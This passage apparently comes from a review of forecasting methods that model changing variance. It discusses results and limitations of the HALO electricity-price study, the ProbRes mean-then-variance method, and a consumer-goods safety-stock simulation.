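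*HALO* (Cataldo, 2026) reports the opposite result for electricity prices. Cataldo added a variance or similar measure of spread to three existing forecasters and tested them on five electricity markets using two measures of accuracy. The modified forecasters did better in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Depending on the forecaster, average squared error fell by between 2.6% and 16.5%, and average absolute error by between 1.7% and 11.0%. Cataldo suggests that electricity prices have changing volatility that a network can learn from, whereas the data in the 2023 study did not.

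The results are promising, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Cataldo trained each model only once, so random differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller improvements. More than half of the 16.5% reduction came from the German market. Both failures were also in Germany, where another forecaster's squared error rose by 6% after the change.

That forecaster also shows why the final test data must stay separate. Cataldo chose new settings for it using data from an earlier period. With the original settings, its squared error for Germany on the test data would have been slightly lower than the unmodified forecaster's, turning one of the two failures into a success. Cataldo rightly did not use the test results to choose between the settings.

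Another approach is to fit the mean first and the variance afterwards. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, do this in three steps:

1. Train any forecaster of the mean and calculate its residuals.
2. Train a second model to predict the logarithm of the squared residuals from their past values.
3. Divide each residual by its predicted volatility. To simulate future outcomes, draw from these scaled residuals at random and multiply each by the volatility predicted for its date.

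The variance model is fitted after the mean, so it cannot weaken the mean's fit. Drawing noise from past residuals also avoids assuming that the noise is normal. But if the mean is wrong, the squared residuals contain its error, and the variance model will fit that error as volatility. The method's theoretical guarantee requires the estimated mean to approach the true one.

ProbRes was best or equal best in 23 of 27 comparisons with three other ways of turning a point forecast into a distribution, using exchange rates, American industrial shares and electricity data. The gains varied widely. With one simple forecaster, the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.015 to 0.010 for exchange rates but only from 0.817 to 0.816 for shares. For electricity with a different forecaster, a simpler method that resampled unscaled residuals gave better intervals.

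### Variance models in safety stock

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues studied a consumer-goods company that had been scaling its safety stock in proportion to the sales forecast. This assumes that, for every product, the standard deviation of forecast errors doubles whenever the forecast doubles. Their method instead estimates the relation separately for each product, allows for correlated errors and non-normal distributions, and sets stock by the share of demand the company wants to meet.

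In a simulation of 153 products using sales from 2025, the new method reduced average inventory by 9.9% and average peak inventory by 19.1%. The company met 97.4% of demand, compared with 96.7% under the old method. But the share of weeks without a shortage fell from 96.1% to 95.3%.

Most of the benefit came from parts of the method other than its treatment of the changing variance. Removing only the step that adjusts the variance to the forecast did not significantly change average stock or service across all products, although the step appeared to help where the variance was strongly related to the forecast.

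That step also mixes bias with noise, because it predicts the squared error from the size of the forecast. If forecasts are too high in busy months, the method treats the bias as extra variance. The researchers acknowledge this, and many of the company's forecasts were too optimistic.

Both methods missed the 98% service target, mainly because of two popular products that accounted for about 35% of the total shortage. Promotions the forecasters had not anticipated caused unusually large errors for these products. Without them, the new method would have met 98.2% of demand. A promotion calendar is probably the better remedy for these two products, since the missing information affects the mean.

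Neither this study nor the work on Halo and ProbRes tested why the variance changed. Both show that a variance model can be useful, but the benefit could come from capturing changes in the noise or from compensating for a missing predictor. A researcher could check by adding a likely predictor, such as planned promotions or expected wind power, and seeing how much of the benefit disappears.
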